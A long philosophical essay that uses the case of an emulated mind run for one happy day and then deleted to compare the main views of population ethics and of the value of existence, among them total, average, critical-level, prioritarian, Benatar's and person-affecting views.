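If a life's value is a sum, enough length can make up for almost any shortcoming. Roger Crisp tests this idea with a story in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), which BLTC Research reprints. An angel offers you a choice between two lives. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, win honours, travel, enjoy himself and die at 77, or an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

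Suppose each of Haydn's days is worth 1 and each of the oyster's is worth a thousandth of that. Haydn's 77 years come to about 28,000, and the oyster needs 28 million days, or about 77,000 years, to match that total. After that the oyster has the better life, and if its pleasure were fainter, it would only have to live longer. Adding up pleasure in this way commits us to that result. We can choose Haydn's life regardless only if we hold that some goods are so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser ones can match them.

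Haydn's example may not defend a one-day life. If value simply adds up, the emulation's day is worth 1,000 oyster days, and an oyster would overtake it in under three years. If no amount of oyster pleasure can match some goods, one day that contained them would be better than any oyster's life, however long. But Haydn's symphonies and reputation took him decades, and a day spent floating in a simulated pool may contain none of what made his life better than the oyster's. The story also compares a rich life with a dull one, whereas the creator at midnight is choosing between one good day and thousands that would be just as good.

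### The James Dean experiments

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three psychological studies of how the ending of a life affects people's judgement of the whole. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24.

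In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an experiment in which participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who died instantly and painlessly in a car accident after an extremely happy life. Her life lasted 30 years in some versions and 60 in others, and some versions added five years that were pleasant but less happy. Different participants read different versions. Doubling the length of Jen's life did not change how desirable participants thought it was, but adding the five less happy years lowered their ratings.

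This gives the creator little support. Participants also rated Jen's total happiness lower when she lived the extra years. Five pleasant years cannot reduce a total, so people seem to have judged her typical or final years instead of adding up her happiness. Their answers are therefore weak evidence for Velleman's view that a life is more than a sum. Diener and colleagues also found that people rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had some additional years that were bad but less so, though adding bad years to someone's life would not be a kindness.

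The choice tested in the experiments also doesn't match the one-day case. The added years were less happy than the earlier ones, whereas the emulation's later days would be as happy as its first. Even a 30-year life is more than 10,000 times as long as one day. And Jen's raters were judging someone else's life from a short description, not deciding whether they would want their own to stop at its best point.

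Rozin and Stellar (2009) extended this work in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*. They argue that events after someone's death shift ratings of their life in much the same way as its ending does, and point out that most earlier studies had changed how pleasant the ending was, not how meaningful. If raters do respond to events that the person never experiences, they are not judging lives as Kraut recommends. This is a fact about the raters, and hedonists can reply that the raters are wrong.

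### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Even if the day is good, the emulation may not be better off for having had it. John Broome argues that nobody can be better off for existing, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break his argument into steps. Suppose that One day is better for the emulation than Never run. Then Never run is worse for it than One day, so it would have been worse for the emulation if the creator had chosen Never run. But then the emulation would never have existed, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Broome therefore rejects the supposition.

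Derek Parfit made the same point more briefly, and McMahan applies it to farm animals. McMahan accepts the uncomfortable consequence that existing isn't worse than never existing, even for an animal whose whole life is agony. Ceasing to exist is different, because someone who already existed could have gone on living. McMahan can therefore say that deletion is worse for the emulation than survival, while denying that starting it made it better off.

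Parfit, McMahan and Krister Bykvist all take the middle position that a life in which the good outweighs the bad can be good for the one who lives it without being better for them than never existing, because "good", unlike "better", need not compare two things. McMahan adds that it can be good to have been caused to exist with such a life. On this view, the creator can say that starting the emulation was good for it, but not that it is better off than if it had never run. McMahan also denies that anyone has an interest in being created, since interests begin only when there is someone to have them.

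Broome goes further and rejects the ordinary idea of a life worth living, if that means a life better than none. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain, he thinks we should speak only of a life worth continuing. The emulation's life is clearly worth continuing at midnight. On Broome's view, then, the creator can call the life worth continuing but not worth living, and that is a reason to leave the computer on.

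Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, defends the opposite view, that existence can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, explain where they think Broome's argument fails. "Better for" relates three things, two outcomes and a person. Outcomes are abstract, so we can compare them even if only one comes about, but a person is concrete and has to exist for the relation to hold. If the creator runs the emulation, One day can therefore be better for it than Never run, but if the creator never runs it, Never run is not worse for it, because it doesn't exist. Broome's absurd conclusion does not follow, because what is true of an existing emulation need not have been true if it had never existed.

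Critics reply that "better for" must mean "gives a higher level of wellbeing", and Never run gives no level. Melinda Roberts avoids this by assigning zero wellbeing to people who never exist, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that makes no sense. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about the one person in its charge. The angel would prefer a good life to begin and a miserable life not to, and it doesn't need to give nonexistence a score to prefer this. The emulation's angel would prefer One day to Never run, and Keep running to both.

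Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve see a problem with this solution. While the creator is still deciding, the angel prefers the emulation to exist, so Never run counts as worse for it. Once the creator has permanently wiped the file, Never run no longer counts as worse for it, although neither outcome has changed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think we should still call Never run worse for the emulation. We can talk sensibly about the children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, as long as we describe them precisely enough to know which possible people we mean. A stored emulation that has never run meets this requirement far better than those children do, because the file specifies its mind in detail.

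Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the appeal to people who don't exist proves too much, because it would imply that no possible world is better than any other for anybody, including people who exist in both. This is a good reason to distrust Broome's argument, and the guardian angel's preferences are hard to dismiss. But the emulation gains nothing further from its life ending after one day, whether that day was better for it than never existing or merely good for it.

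### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, agrees that we can compare existing with never existing, and thinks that existing is always worse. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), he bases this on four claims. Pain is bad, and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

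Nobody misses the emulation's pleasures under Never run, so they give One day no advantage. Any pain it feels is a disadvantage compared with Never run. Even a very happy day might include some hunger before lunch, and for Benatar that is enough to make starting the emulation a harm to it, however much pleasure follows. He applies the same reasoning to David Boonin's example of a Lucky Child, who will experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Boonin thinks the parents are permitted to have this child, but Benatar thinks coming into existence would harm it.

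Benatar defends his asymmetry mainly by arguing that it explains other beliefs that many people share. Most of us think that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. We feel sad for people who suffer far away, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Rivka Weinberg offers the simpler explanation that only people who exist at some time have interests, so failing to create a happy person sets back no one's interests. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens if we fail in the supposed duty to create happy people, and that if we fulfilled it, there would be a real person whose interests we had advanced.

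Benatar's second argument, as Elizabeth Harman reports it in *Critical Study of Better Never to Have Been* (2009), starts from the common view that it is wrong to create someone whose life would be sufficiently worse than a typical human life. Benatar asks why our own lives should set the standard when we can imagine much better ones. The one-day life shows how unclear the standard is, because it contains less hardship than almost any human life but also far less of everything good.

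The creator's best hope is a day with nothing bad in it, not even an itch, which someone who controls every simulated sensation might come close to providing. Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, quotes Benatar as saying that a life with only good in it "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. Perfect happiness would therefore remove Benatar's objection to creating the emulation, but it wouldn't give the creator a reason to do so.

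Brown shows that this leads to trouble, with an example that closely matches the creator's options. Jemima might never exist, might exist with some pleasure and no pain, or might exist with more pleasure and no pain. Benatar seems committed to saying that each painless life is exactly as good for her as never existing. The two lives should then be equally good, but the one with more pleasure is obviously better. In the same way, a painless One day and a painless Keep running would each be equal to Never run, and so to each other, although Keep running contains 9,999 more happy days. Benatar might answer that being indifferent between two options doesn't make them exactly equal, but he would then have to explain what the indifference means.

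Benatar also regards death as bad in itself. In an interview with Oxford University Press (2017), he said that death is part of our misfortune because it annihilates us, even when it is the lesser of two evils. If he is right, the emulation's life includes something bad even if its day is painless, because deleting it annihilates someone. Keeping it running only postpones that annihilation, unless it runs forever. His view therefore counts against starting the emulation and against deleting it once it is running.

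Travis Timmerman, in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, objects that if annihilation were bad in itself, it would make sense to accept considerable pain to avoid it, even when the extra life contained nothing good. An emulation would then have reason to put up with a toothache just to keep running in an empty room. This seems wrong, which suggests that deletion is bad for the emulation because it loses the happy days it would otherwise have had.

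## How total, average and critical-level views rank the options

We can ask which option makes the world better, rather than which is better for the emulation. Greaves's *Population axiology* uses its title for the part of population ethics that ranks outcomes from better to worse. These rankings usually depend only on how much lifetime wellbeing each person has, not on who the people are. Someone can agree with Broome that One day can't be better for the emulation than Never run and still think that One day makes the world better.

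In the formulas below, wᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of person i, n is the number of people who ever live, and Σ means the sum over all of these people. The unit is still one happy subjective day. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give a reason to use subjective time, which is that a mind running on a fast machine for one calendar year could experience thousands of years, and it gains the years it experiences. Each person other than the emulation has the same wellbeing under all three options.

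### The total view

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing:

V = Σ wᵢ

If everyone else's wellbeing adds up to T, then Never run has a value of T, One day has T + 1, and Keep running has T + 10,000. T is the same in all three, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which is still Keep running, then One day, then Never run.

This ranking depends on the zero point. Greaves notes that the total view needs one, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. Someone who thought the false memories spoiled the emulation's days, and scored each day at −0.1, would get totals of 0, −0.1 and −1,000, which reverses the order.

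If the emulation's days would be happy and computing time is free, the total view implies that starting the emulation is good and deleting it is bad. (If computing time is scarce, the other 9,999 days might go to other minds, which could change the result.) Both verdicts come from adding up happy days, and a missing day counts the same whether somebody died or nobody was ever there to have it. Suppose one creator never starts the emulation, so the world has 10,000 fewer happy days than it could have had. Another runs it and deletes it at midnight, so the world has 9,999 fewer. The total view ranks the first outcome as slightly worse, though most people would think the second creator had done something far more serious.

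Someone who holds the total view can accept that reaction, because the view ranks outcomes and does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Greaves points out that people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results still need a ranking of outcomes. They limit how far that ranking should guide us, and a rule against killing could be one of those limits.

### The best option or a good enough one

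A maximiser holds that an act is right only if no available alternative has a better outcome. In the morning the creator could choose Keep running, so One day is wrong even though it is better than Never run. Never run is also wrong, by a slightly larger margin. So a maximiser who blames the creator for the deletion must also blame everyone who had a spare computer and didn't use it to run an emulation.

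Greaves remarks that maximising may not be the right link between better outcomes and duty. A satisficing theory requires only an outcome that is good enough, so the answer depends on what counts as enough. Suppose an act passes if its outcome is at least as good as that of doing nothing. In the morning, doing nothing means the emulation never runs, so One day, which includes the deletion, passes by 1 unit. At 11 p.m., doing nothing means the emulation goes on living, so the same deletion fails by 9,999 units.

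A satisficer can defend One day against Never run, but needs a further argument to defend the deletion. The creator might judge the deletion by the morning's standard, which allows it as long as the world ends up no worse than if the emulation had never run. But that standard would also allow parents to kill their twenty-year-old painlessly after a happy childhood.

### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in everyone's lives, then for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

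People usually picture the second population as leading long, drab lives, but short, happy lives lead to the same result. The emulation's day is as good as anyone's, but its lifetime wellbeing is only 1, which is barely above zero when a long human life might score 25,000. Ten billion people with 25,000 happy days each have a total of 250 trillion units of wellbeing. On the total view, a world of slightly more than 250 trillion emulations that each live one happy day would be better.

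It is hard to say whether this version of the Repugnant Conclusion is as repugnant as the usual one. A visitor to the world of one-day lives would see nobody bored or struggling, but also no old friendships and no work that took a week, and everyone they met would be dead by midnight. Anyone who thinks, as Velleman does, that a life's value is more than the sum of its moments could say that 1 is too high a score for such a life. Someone who accepts the score but still rejects the conclusion has to object to adding up scores across lives.

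A forum post, *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, reaches the same conclusion in small steps. Alice could live happily for 80 years, or Alice and Bob could each live happily for 79. The second seems better, since Bob's whole life is surely worth the year Alice loses. Three people with 78 years each seem better again, and continuing this way leads to a crowd of people who each live for one minute. The post presents each step as an improvement and the final outcome as silly.

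If each step in the story adds one person and takes a year from everyone, the total rises from 80 years only until it reaches 1,640, when 40 people live for 41 years each. It is the same with 41 people, then falls, returning to 80 years when 80 people live for one year each. To keep the total rising, later steps must add people faster. A step that halves everyone's life, for example, must more than double the number of people. That choice no longer resembles giving up one year so that Bob can have a life.

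Parfit's puzzle doesn't depend on adding up totals, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives an argument that relies on two weaker assumptions, and we can restate it with lifespans. The first world has 1,000 people who each have 25,000 happy days. The second adds another 1,000 who each have 5,000 and whose existence affects nobody else, which seems no worse. The third has 2,000 people who each have 16,000 days. It has a higher average than the second world (16,000 rather than 15,000) and no inequality, so it seems better than the second, and therefore better than the first. Repeating these two steps eventually gives us an enormous population of one-day lives.

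We could avoid the conclusion by holding that adding happy people who harm nobody sometimes makes the world worse, or that we can't always compare populations of different sizes. Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, names Hudson, Tännsjö and Huemer among the defenders of the total view.

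### The average view

On the average view, the value of an outcome is the lifetime wellbeing of the average person:

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢ

Suppose the world contains 1,000 other people, who each live for 31,250 days, or almost 86 years. Their days are worth 0.8 on average, because ordinary life includes pain and chores, so each has a lifetime wellbeing of 25,000. The average is then 25,000 under Never run, about 24,975 under One day and about 24,985 under Keep running. The average view therefore ranks Never run first, Keep running second and One day last. Even 27 happy years lower the average, because the emulation would need 25,000 happy days to match it.

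The creator may find it odd that the average view counts a happy day that harms nobody against the world. More strangely, the view ranks creating one miserable emulation above creating two that each have one happy day. Adding one emulation that suffers for long enough to have a lifetime wellbeing of −10,000 would lower the average to about 24,965, while adding the two happy ones would lower it to about 24,950. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion, and Greaves treats it as at least as serious a problem as the repugnant conclusion.

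We could take the average over days instead of lives, dividing the world's total wellbeing by the total number of days lived. The average day in this world is worth 0.8 and each of the emulation's days is worth 1, so One day raises the average very slightly and Keep running raises it more. This ranks the options in the same order as the total view.

But this depends on the emulation being happier than most people. If the average day were worth 1.1, each of its happy days would lower the average, and on the averaging view the creator would improve the world by deleting it as early as possible. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls this the Early Death objection and traces a version of it to Thomas Hurka, who objected that averaging would require us to kill people with less happiness ahead of them than the average. Grill replies that we should average over whole lives. An early death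 usually makes a life worse, so it lowers that average too, as it does in the emulation's case.

Grill wants to avoid another awkward result. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether the emulation's life improves the world depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Grill instead averages the lifetime wellbeing of people whose lives start in the same year, then adds up the averages for all the years. The emulation counts only in the year it starts, where one day still does worse than 10,000 days.

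It matters that Grill counts each life only once. In one of Grill's examples, one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime wellbeing of 90. Another could live for 80 years with a lifetime wellbeing of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If each life counted towards the average in every year it lasted, the earlier death would make the world better by 130 units, because the less happy person would lower the average for ten fewer years. A creator could use the same accounting to justify deleting an emulation so that it would not count towards the next year's average.

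### The critical-level view

On the critical-level view, adding someone improves the world only if their lifetime wellbeing exceeds a fixed positive level, c:

V = Σ (wᵢ − c)

*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) studies principles of this kind in a model where people's lifespans and birth dates can vary, as well as their number and wellbeing. Suppose the critical level c is 1,000, the wellbeing in about two years and nine months of happy days. One day then contributes 1 − 1,000 = −999, and Keep running contributes 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. Never run adds nobody, so it contributes 0. Keep running is therefore best and One day is worst. On this view, a creator who knows that the emulation will have to be shut down at midnight should not start it.

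The critical-level view subtracts 1,000 units once for each life, however long it lasts. At 11 p.m. the emulation already exists, so the subtraction applies whether it lives on or is deleted. The gap between those two options is 9,000 − (−999) = 9,999, the same as on the total view. People who hold the two views can therefore disagree about whether to start a one-day emulation but still agree about deleting it.

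The critical level keeps one-day lives from outweighing long ones, because each one-day life lowers the total. But Parfit (2016) observes that people who take this view still accept a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population of lives just above the critical level is better than any population of very good lives. Here, the first population would be a huge number of people who each live for 1,001 happy days.

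Raising the level makes this easier to accept but creates another problem. With c at 1,000, ten happy one-day emulations contribute −9,990, while one emulation whose life is worth −5,000 contributes −6,000. The view therefore implies that creating the sufferer is better than creating the ten happy ones, which is the sadistic conclusion again. Greaves describes this as a dilemma, since a low level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion and a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse. A level of 1,000 also implies that a child who lived happily and died at two made the world worse by being born, even if we leave out the parents' grief. That is far harder to accept than the claim that the world would have been better if the child had lived.

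### Whether the level belongs to lives or to days

We could avoid that result by applying the critical level to each day. If a day counts for its wellbeing minus 0.2, the emulation's happy day contributes 0.8 and 10,000 such days contribute 8,000. One day then ranks above Never run, and each of the child's happy days counts in favour of the child's life.

But a day worth 0.1 now counts as −0.1. If an old woman's remaining days will be mildly pleasant, each is good for her but would make the world worse, so her early death would improve it. A critical level for whole lives doesn't have this effect, because an extra good day always raises the value of a life that has already begun. That seems a strong reason to attach the level to lives if we have one at all. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, likewise compare outcomes by lifetime wellbeing and define neutrality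 for whole lives.

Any single critical level looks arbitrary. If the level is 1,000, a life of 999 happy days makes the world worse and a life of 1,001 makes it better. Some philosophers instead use a range of levels, and count one outcome as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every level in the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1,000. One day contributes 1 at level 0 and −999 at level 1,000, so it is neither better nor worse than Never run. The two aren't equally good either, because a slightly happier day would still be neither better nor worse than Never run. Keep running contributes between 9,000 and 10,000, so at every level it beats Never run, and it beats One day by 9,999. According to Thornley, Broome holds that within the range it is indeterminate whether adding the life is an improvement, while Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that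 the two outcomes are "on a par".

This fits the common feeling that there is little reason for or against making a one-day emulation. But it also lets the emulation cancel out good and bad things that clearly matter, which is why Thornley calls this kind of neutrality greedy. Suppose that starting the emulation would also give an existing person 500 extra happy days. The contribution is then between −499 and 501, so we still can't call the result an improvement, even though the only other change is a happy day for the emulation.

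Gustafsson accepts this in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*. Thornley reports that Gustafsson uses one range for moments and another for whole lives, and calls lives within the range "undistinguished", meaning not good, bad or neutral. Gustafsson puts very short lives that are only moderately good in this class, and thinks it shouldn't seem strange that a large enough number of them can't be compared with a population of very bad lives. It does seem strange if we think of the emulation's happy day, which has nothing in common with a very bad life except that it is hard to compare with never existing.

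### The prioritarian view

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is worse off. To express this, they apply a function f to each person's lifetime wellbeing before adding:

V = Σ f(wᵢ)

The function always rises, so more wellbeing is always better, but it is concave, so it rises less and less steeply, and f(0) = 0. The square root is one example for lives with wellbeing of zero or more. The emulation contributes √1 = 1 under One day and √10,000 = 100 under Keep running. Never run contributes 0 because there is nobody to add to the sum. The order is the same as on the total view, but the loss from deletion shrinks from 9,999 to 99.

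If the same people exist whatever we do, we can subtract 5 from everyone's score without changing any comparison. The condition f(0) = 0 therefore matters only when the number of people varies. With f(w) = √w − 5, One day would contribute −4, and creating someone would improve the world only if their lifetime wellbeing exceeded 25, so 25 would act as a critical level.

Under the square root, the earliest of the lost days matter most. A second happy day would raise the emulation's contribution by about 0.41, but the ten-thousandth would raise it by only 0.005. Measured by lifetime wellbeing, the emulation at midnight is one of the worst-off people there has ever been, so a prioritarian has an unusually strong reason to give it a second day. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that if it is very unfair to die young when others live long lives, digital minds with long potential lifespans but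 short life expectancies may have an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.

The table gives each option's contribution compared with Never run, using the numbers above. For the average views, it gives the change in the average.

| View | Never run | One day | Keep running | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | Keep running, One day, Never run |
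| Average over lives | 0 | −25 | −15 | Never run, Keep running, One day |
| Average over days | 0 | +0.000000006 | +0.00006 | Keep running, One day, Never run |
| Critical level of 1,000 per life | 0 | −999 | 9,000 | Keep running, Never run, One day |
| Range of levels from 0 to 1,000 | 0 | −999 to 1 | 9,000 to 10,000 | Keep running; the other two are not comparable |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 0 | 1 | 100 | Keep running, One day, Never run |

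Keep running ranks above One day in every row. The views differ only in where they place Never run, so choosing among them does little to help a creator defend the deletion. The exception is averaging over days in a world where most people are happier than the emulation, but few philosophers would want to defend the deletion that way.

### What surveys have found

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested some of these ideas in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.08. These ratings are about equally far from 4, so participants thought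 adding a happy person was roughly as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Few of them seem to have shared the view, popular among philosophers, that adding happy people is neutral.

When the test was repeated with 369 people, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding one to a world of ten billion neutral people scored 4.74. On the total view, the starting population should make no difference. The result fits the average view better, since one person sets the whole average in an empty world but barely changes it in a world of ten billion. It also fits "variable value" views, which Greaves describes as a compromise. On these views, extra people add a lot of value when the population is small and less as it grows.

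Other experiments found that people consider both total and average happiness. Among 461 participants, most preferred 100,000 people at happiness level 90 to 1,000 people at level 100, as the total view implies. But they preferred the same 1,000 people to a billion at level 50. Participants' answers moved towards the total view when the researchers told them to think hard instead of following their first reaction.

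The experiment closest to the one-day case had 482 participants. They compared a world of 1,000 people at level 100 with a world containing the same people and another 1,000 at level 10, living too far away for the groups ever to meet. On average, participants preferred the world without the extra people, even though they had accepted that lives at level 10 were worth living. This preference seems to count against adding a one-day life to a world of long ones. But participants also tended to think it better to add 1,000 people at level −90 to a world of 1,000 people at level −100, which improves the average by creating people in terrible misery. Judgements that favour doing this are a poor guide to whether the emulation should run.

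The wording of the question also seems to matter. When Caviola and colleagues asked the same participants in general terms about adding new people who were happy, but less happy than average, the participants rated this as good (4.85 out of 7). Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised the research but warned that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some of the results seem to contradict each other. For instance, 278 participants in another experiment thought that about 61% of people would have to be happy for a world to be worth having, even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, but when people judged adding one person at a time, they gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

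In these tests, the researchers varied how happy the added people were but not how long they lived. A participant who gave a high rating to adding someone with "a life full of bliss and joy" was presumably imagining a life that lasted decades.

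## How person-affecting views rank the options

Jan Narveson, an early defender of the person-affecting view, described himself as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *Introduction*, an online essay on utilitarianism, quotes the line to sum up what many utilitarians believe. If Narveson is right, the happy day ahead is no reason to start the emulation, and a creator who never starts it does nothing wrong. But the slogan doesn't settle the one-day case, because it is neutral only about creating happy people, and the emulated person already exists when the creator shuts the emulation down.

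### Narveson's argument and the asymmetry

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) interpreted the classical utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness of the greatest number to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, rather than that there should be as many happy people as possible. A rule of this form gives nobody a reason to create more people, just as "if you have a dog, walk it" gives nobody a reason to buy a dog.

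Never running the emulation cannot break this rule, because then there is no emulation that could have been happier. Running it for one day seems to break the rule, because the emulation could have had 9,999 more happy days. The creator might answer that the emulation was as happy as possible for as long as it existed, but that reading of the rule would also allow anyone to kill a cheerful adult painlessly.

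*Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967) holds that if a child would be miserable, that is a reason not to have it. On this view, there can be a duty to avoid having children, but never a duty to have them for their own sake. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley states it as a claim about right and wrong: if nothing else is at stake, it is always wrong to create someone who would have a bad life, and never wrong not to create someone who would have a good one.

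Many people find both halves obvious, and the second also has some appeal as a criticism of the total view. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* opens with the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that some of his colleagues deplore not only a person who lacks happiness but also happiness that lacks a person.

But the asymmetry covers only the choice between creating someone and not creating them. It implies that Never run is permissible and that starting an emulation for a day of agony is wrong. It doesn't settle whether to give the same person a short good life or a much longer one.

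### Who counts in the morning and at night

To apply the asymmetry to the one-day case, we need to know whose wellbeing counts. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, distinguishes several answers that philosophers often conflate. Suppose the creator decides at 8 a.m. whether to start the emulation and at 11 p.m. whether to delete it.

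Presentists count only people who exist when the choice is made. At 8 a.m. the emulation doesn't exist, so neither its one day nor its 10,000 days count. The options affect nobody else, so all three are permissible, and the creator may start the emulation while intending to delete it. At 11 p.m. the emulation exists, so its remaining 9,999 days count in full. No competing interest weighs against them, so deleting it is wrong.

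The plan was permissible at 8 a.m. but is impermissible to carry out at 11 p.m., even though the creator has learned nothing new during the day. These verdicts are consistent because starting an emulation and deleting one are different acts. But a creator who knows they will do the right thing at night cannot expect to end up with One day, so their real choice in the morning is between Never run and Keep running.

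A creator could set a shutdown timer that nobody can cancel, and then start the emulation. A presentist has no objection, because the emulation doesn't yet exist when the creator makes these choices, and once it exists there is no decision left to make. A presentist would also have no objection if the timer triggered ten years of pain. Presentism therefore lacks the half of the asymmetry that almost everyone accepts, that it is wrong to create a miserable life, and this seems a good reason to reject it.

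Necessitarians count people who exist, or will exist, whatever the agent chooses. In the one-day case this gives the same answers as presentism, because the emulation's existence depends on the choice at 8 a.m. but not on the choice at 11 p.m. The two views give different answers if a colleague will start the emulation at noon regardless, and the creator's only choice at 8 a.m. is whether to set the timer. A presentist ignores the emulation because it doesn't exist yet, while a necessitarian counts it because it will exist either way, and so concludes that setting the timer is wrong.

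Necessitarianism also does not forbid creating a miserable emulation, since the emulation's existence depends on the creator. A common repair is to count everyone's misery but only some people's happiness, as Arrhenius describes for a closely related view. This restores the asymmetry but makes no difference to One day, which contains no misery.

Actualists count everyone who has existed, exists now or will exist in the actual world. If the creator chooses One day or Keep running, the emulation is an actual person, and One day is wrong because of the 9,999 days the emulation would lose, which count even before it is started. If the creator chooses Never run, there is no such person, and One day would have been permissible. Because the verdict on One day depends on what the creator chooses, actualism gives little guidance to a creator who is still deciding.

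Actualism can also give the same answers as presentism, depending on when a possible person becomes actual. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* suggests that people whose existence depends on our future choices are merely possible, at least until we cause them to exist. On that view, the emulation doesn't count at 8 a.m., whatever the creator is about to do.

| View | Who counts | Choosing One day at 8 a.m. | Deleting at 11 p.m. |
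|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who exist at the time of the choice | Permissible | Wrong |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist whatever the agent chooses | Permissible | Wrong |
| Actualism | People who ever exist, given what the agent in fact does | Wrong if the creator in fact starts the emulation, otherwise permissible | Wrong |

In *The parent trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) raise another problem for theories on which an act's rightness depends on whether somebody performs it. They argue that, on every such theory in the literature, the mere presence of wrong options can create a duty to make happy people, even if doing so leaves the parent worse off. This is strange because the asymmetry was supposed to rule out such duties.

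### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists disagree about whose wellbeing matters. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks it is more important to ask how wellbeing matters. On the total view, wellbeing is something to promote, whether in an existing life or a new one. Frick thinks wellbeing matters because people matter, not the reverse, so our reasons to give someone a good life depend on that person existing.

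He compares this with promising. I have a reason not to make a promise that I can't keep, but the fact that I could keep a promise is no reason to make it. Nobody improves the world by promising to tie their shoelaces and then tying them. Frick thinks that creating people works the same way, and he expresses it as a conditional requirement:

I have a reason to (if I create a person, make sure that this person's life is worth living).

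The brackets show that the reason applies to the whole conditional. I can comply by creating nobody or by creating someone and giving them a good life, and I fail only if I create someone whose life is bad.

If the emulation would suffer whatever the creator did, the only way to comply with the requirement is not to start it. Once the emulation is running, not creating it is no longer an option, so the creator can comply only by making its life good. If it could be happy but nobody has started it, the creator has no duty to start it. The requirement therefore gives both halves of the asymmetry without ignoring anyone.

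On most theories, a life of one happy day is worth living. It therefore meets the requirement as it stands, and Frick needs a stronger one to object to it. He discusses a pregnant woman who could have a simple, cheap procedure that would make her child very happy instead of moderately happy. She clearly has a strong reason to have the procedure, even though the child's life would be worth living either way. To explain this, Frick adds a requirement that we make the life of anyone we create as good as possible.

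The creator can meet this stronger requirement by choosing Never run or Keep running, but not One day. By 11 p.m. the emulation exists, so only Keep running meets it. Frick can therefore explain why the creator may choose not to run the emulation in the morning but must keep it running at night. The same explanation applies to a creator who sets an uncancellable timer at 8 a.m. and then starts the emulation, because they have created someone without making that person's life as good as possible.

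The comparison with promising helps Frick less than it first appears. If I promise to water your plants for one day and do so, I have kept my promise completely. A creator might similarly say that they took responsibility for only one day of the emulation's life. But the creator doesn't decide what is good for the emulation in the way that I decide what my promise covers.

Aaron (2022) argues that promising and Frick's other comparisons don't match the asymmetry closely enough. Aaron also argues that we could still have a reason to create happy people even if we act for people's sake when we benefit them. *Against conditional beneficence*, a forum post, objects that Frick uses "state-regarding reasons" for two different things, one of which is a reason to bring valuable things into existence. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) critically examine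 the conditional requirement and its two rules, but still find the account more plausible than earlier ones.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

So far, the verdicts have been about what the creator may do. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality might also want to rank the outcomes, and the obvious way is to say that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. John Broome has shown that this can't be right. With the numbers from the one-day case, the argument goes:

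1. Adding a life worth 1 leaves the world equally good, so One day is exactly as good as Never run.
2. Adding a life worth 10,000 leaves the world equally good, so Keep running is exactly as good as Never run.
3. If two things are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other. One day is therefore exactly as good as Keep running.
4. But Keep running is better than One day, because the same people exist in both, the emulation is 9,999 happy days better off and nobody is worse off.

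The last two steps contradict each other. It is hard to deny that Keep running is better, so at least one of the first two claims must be false.

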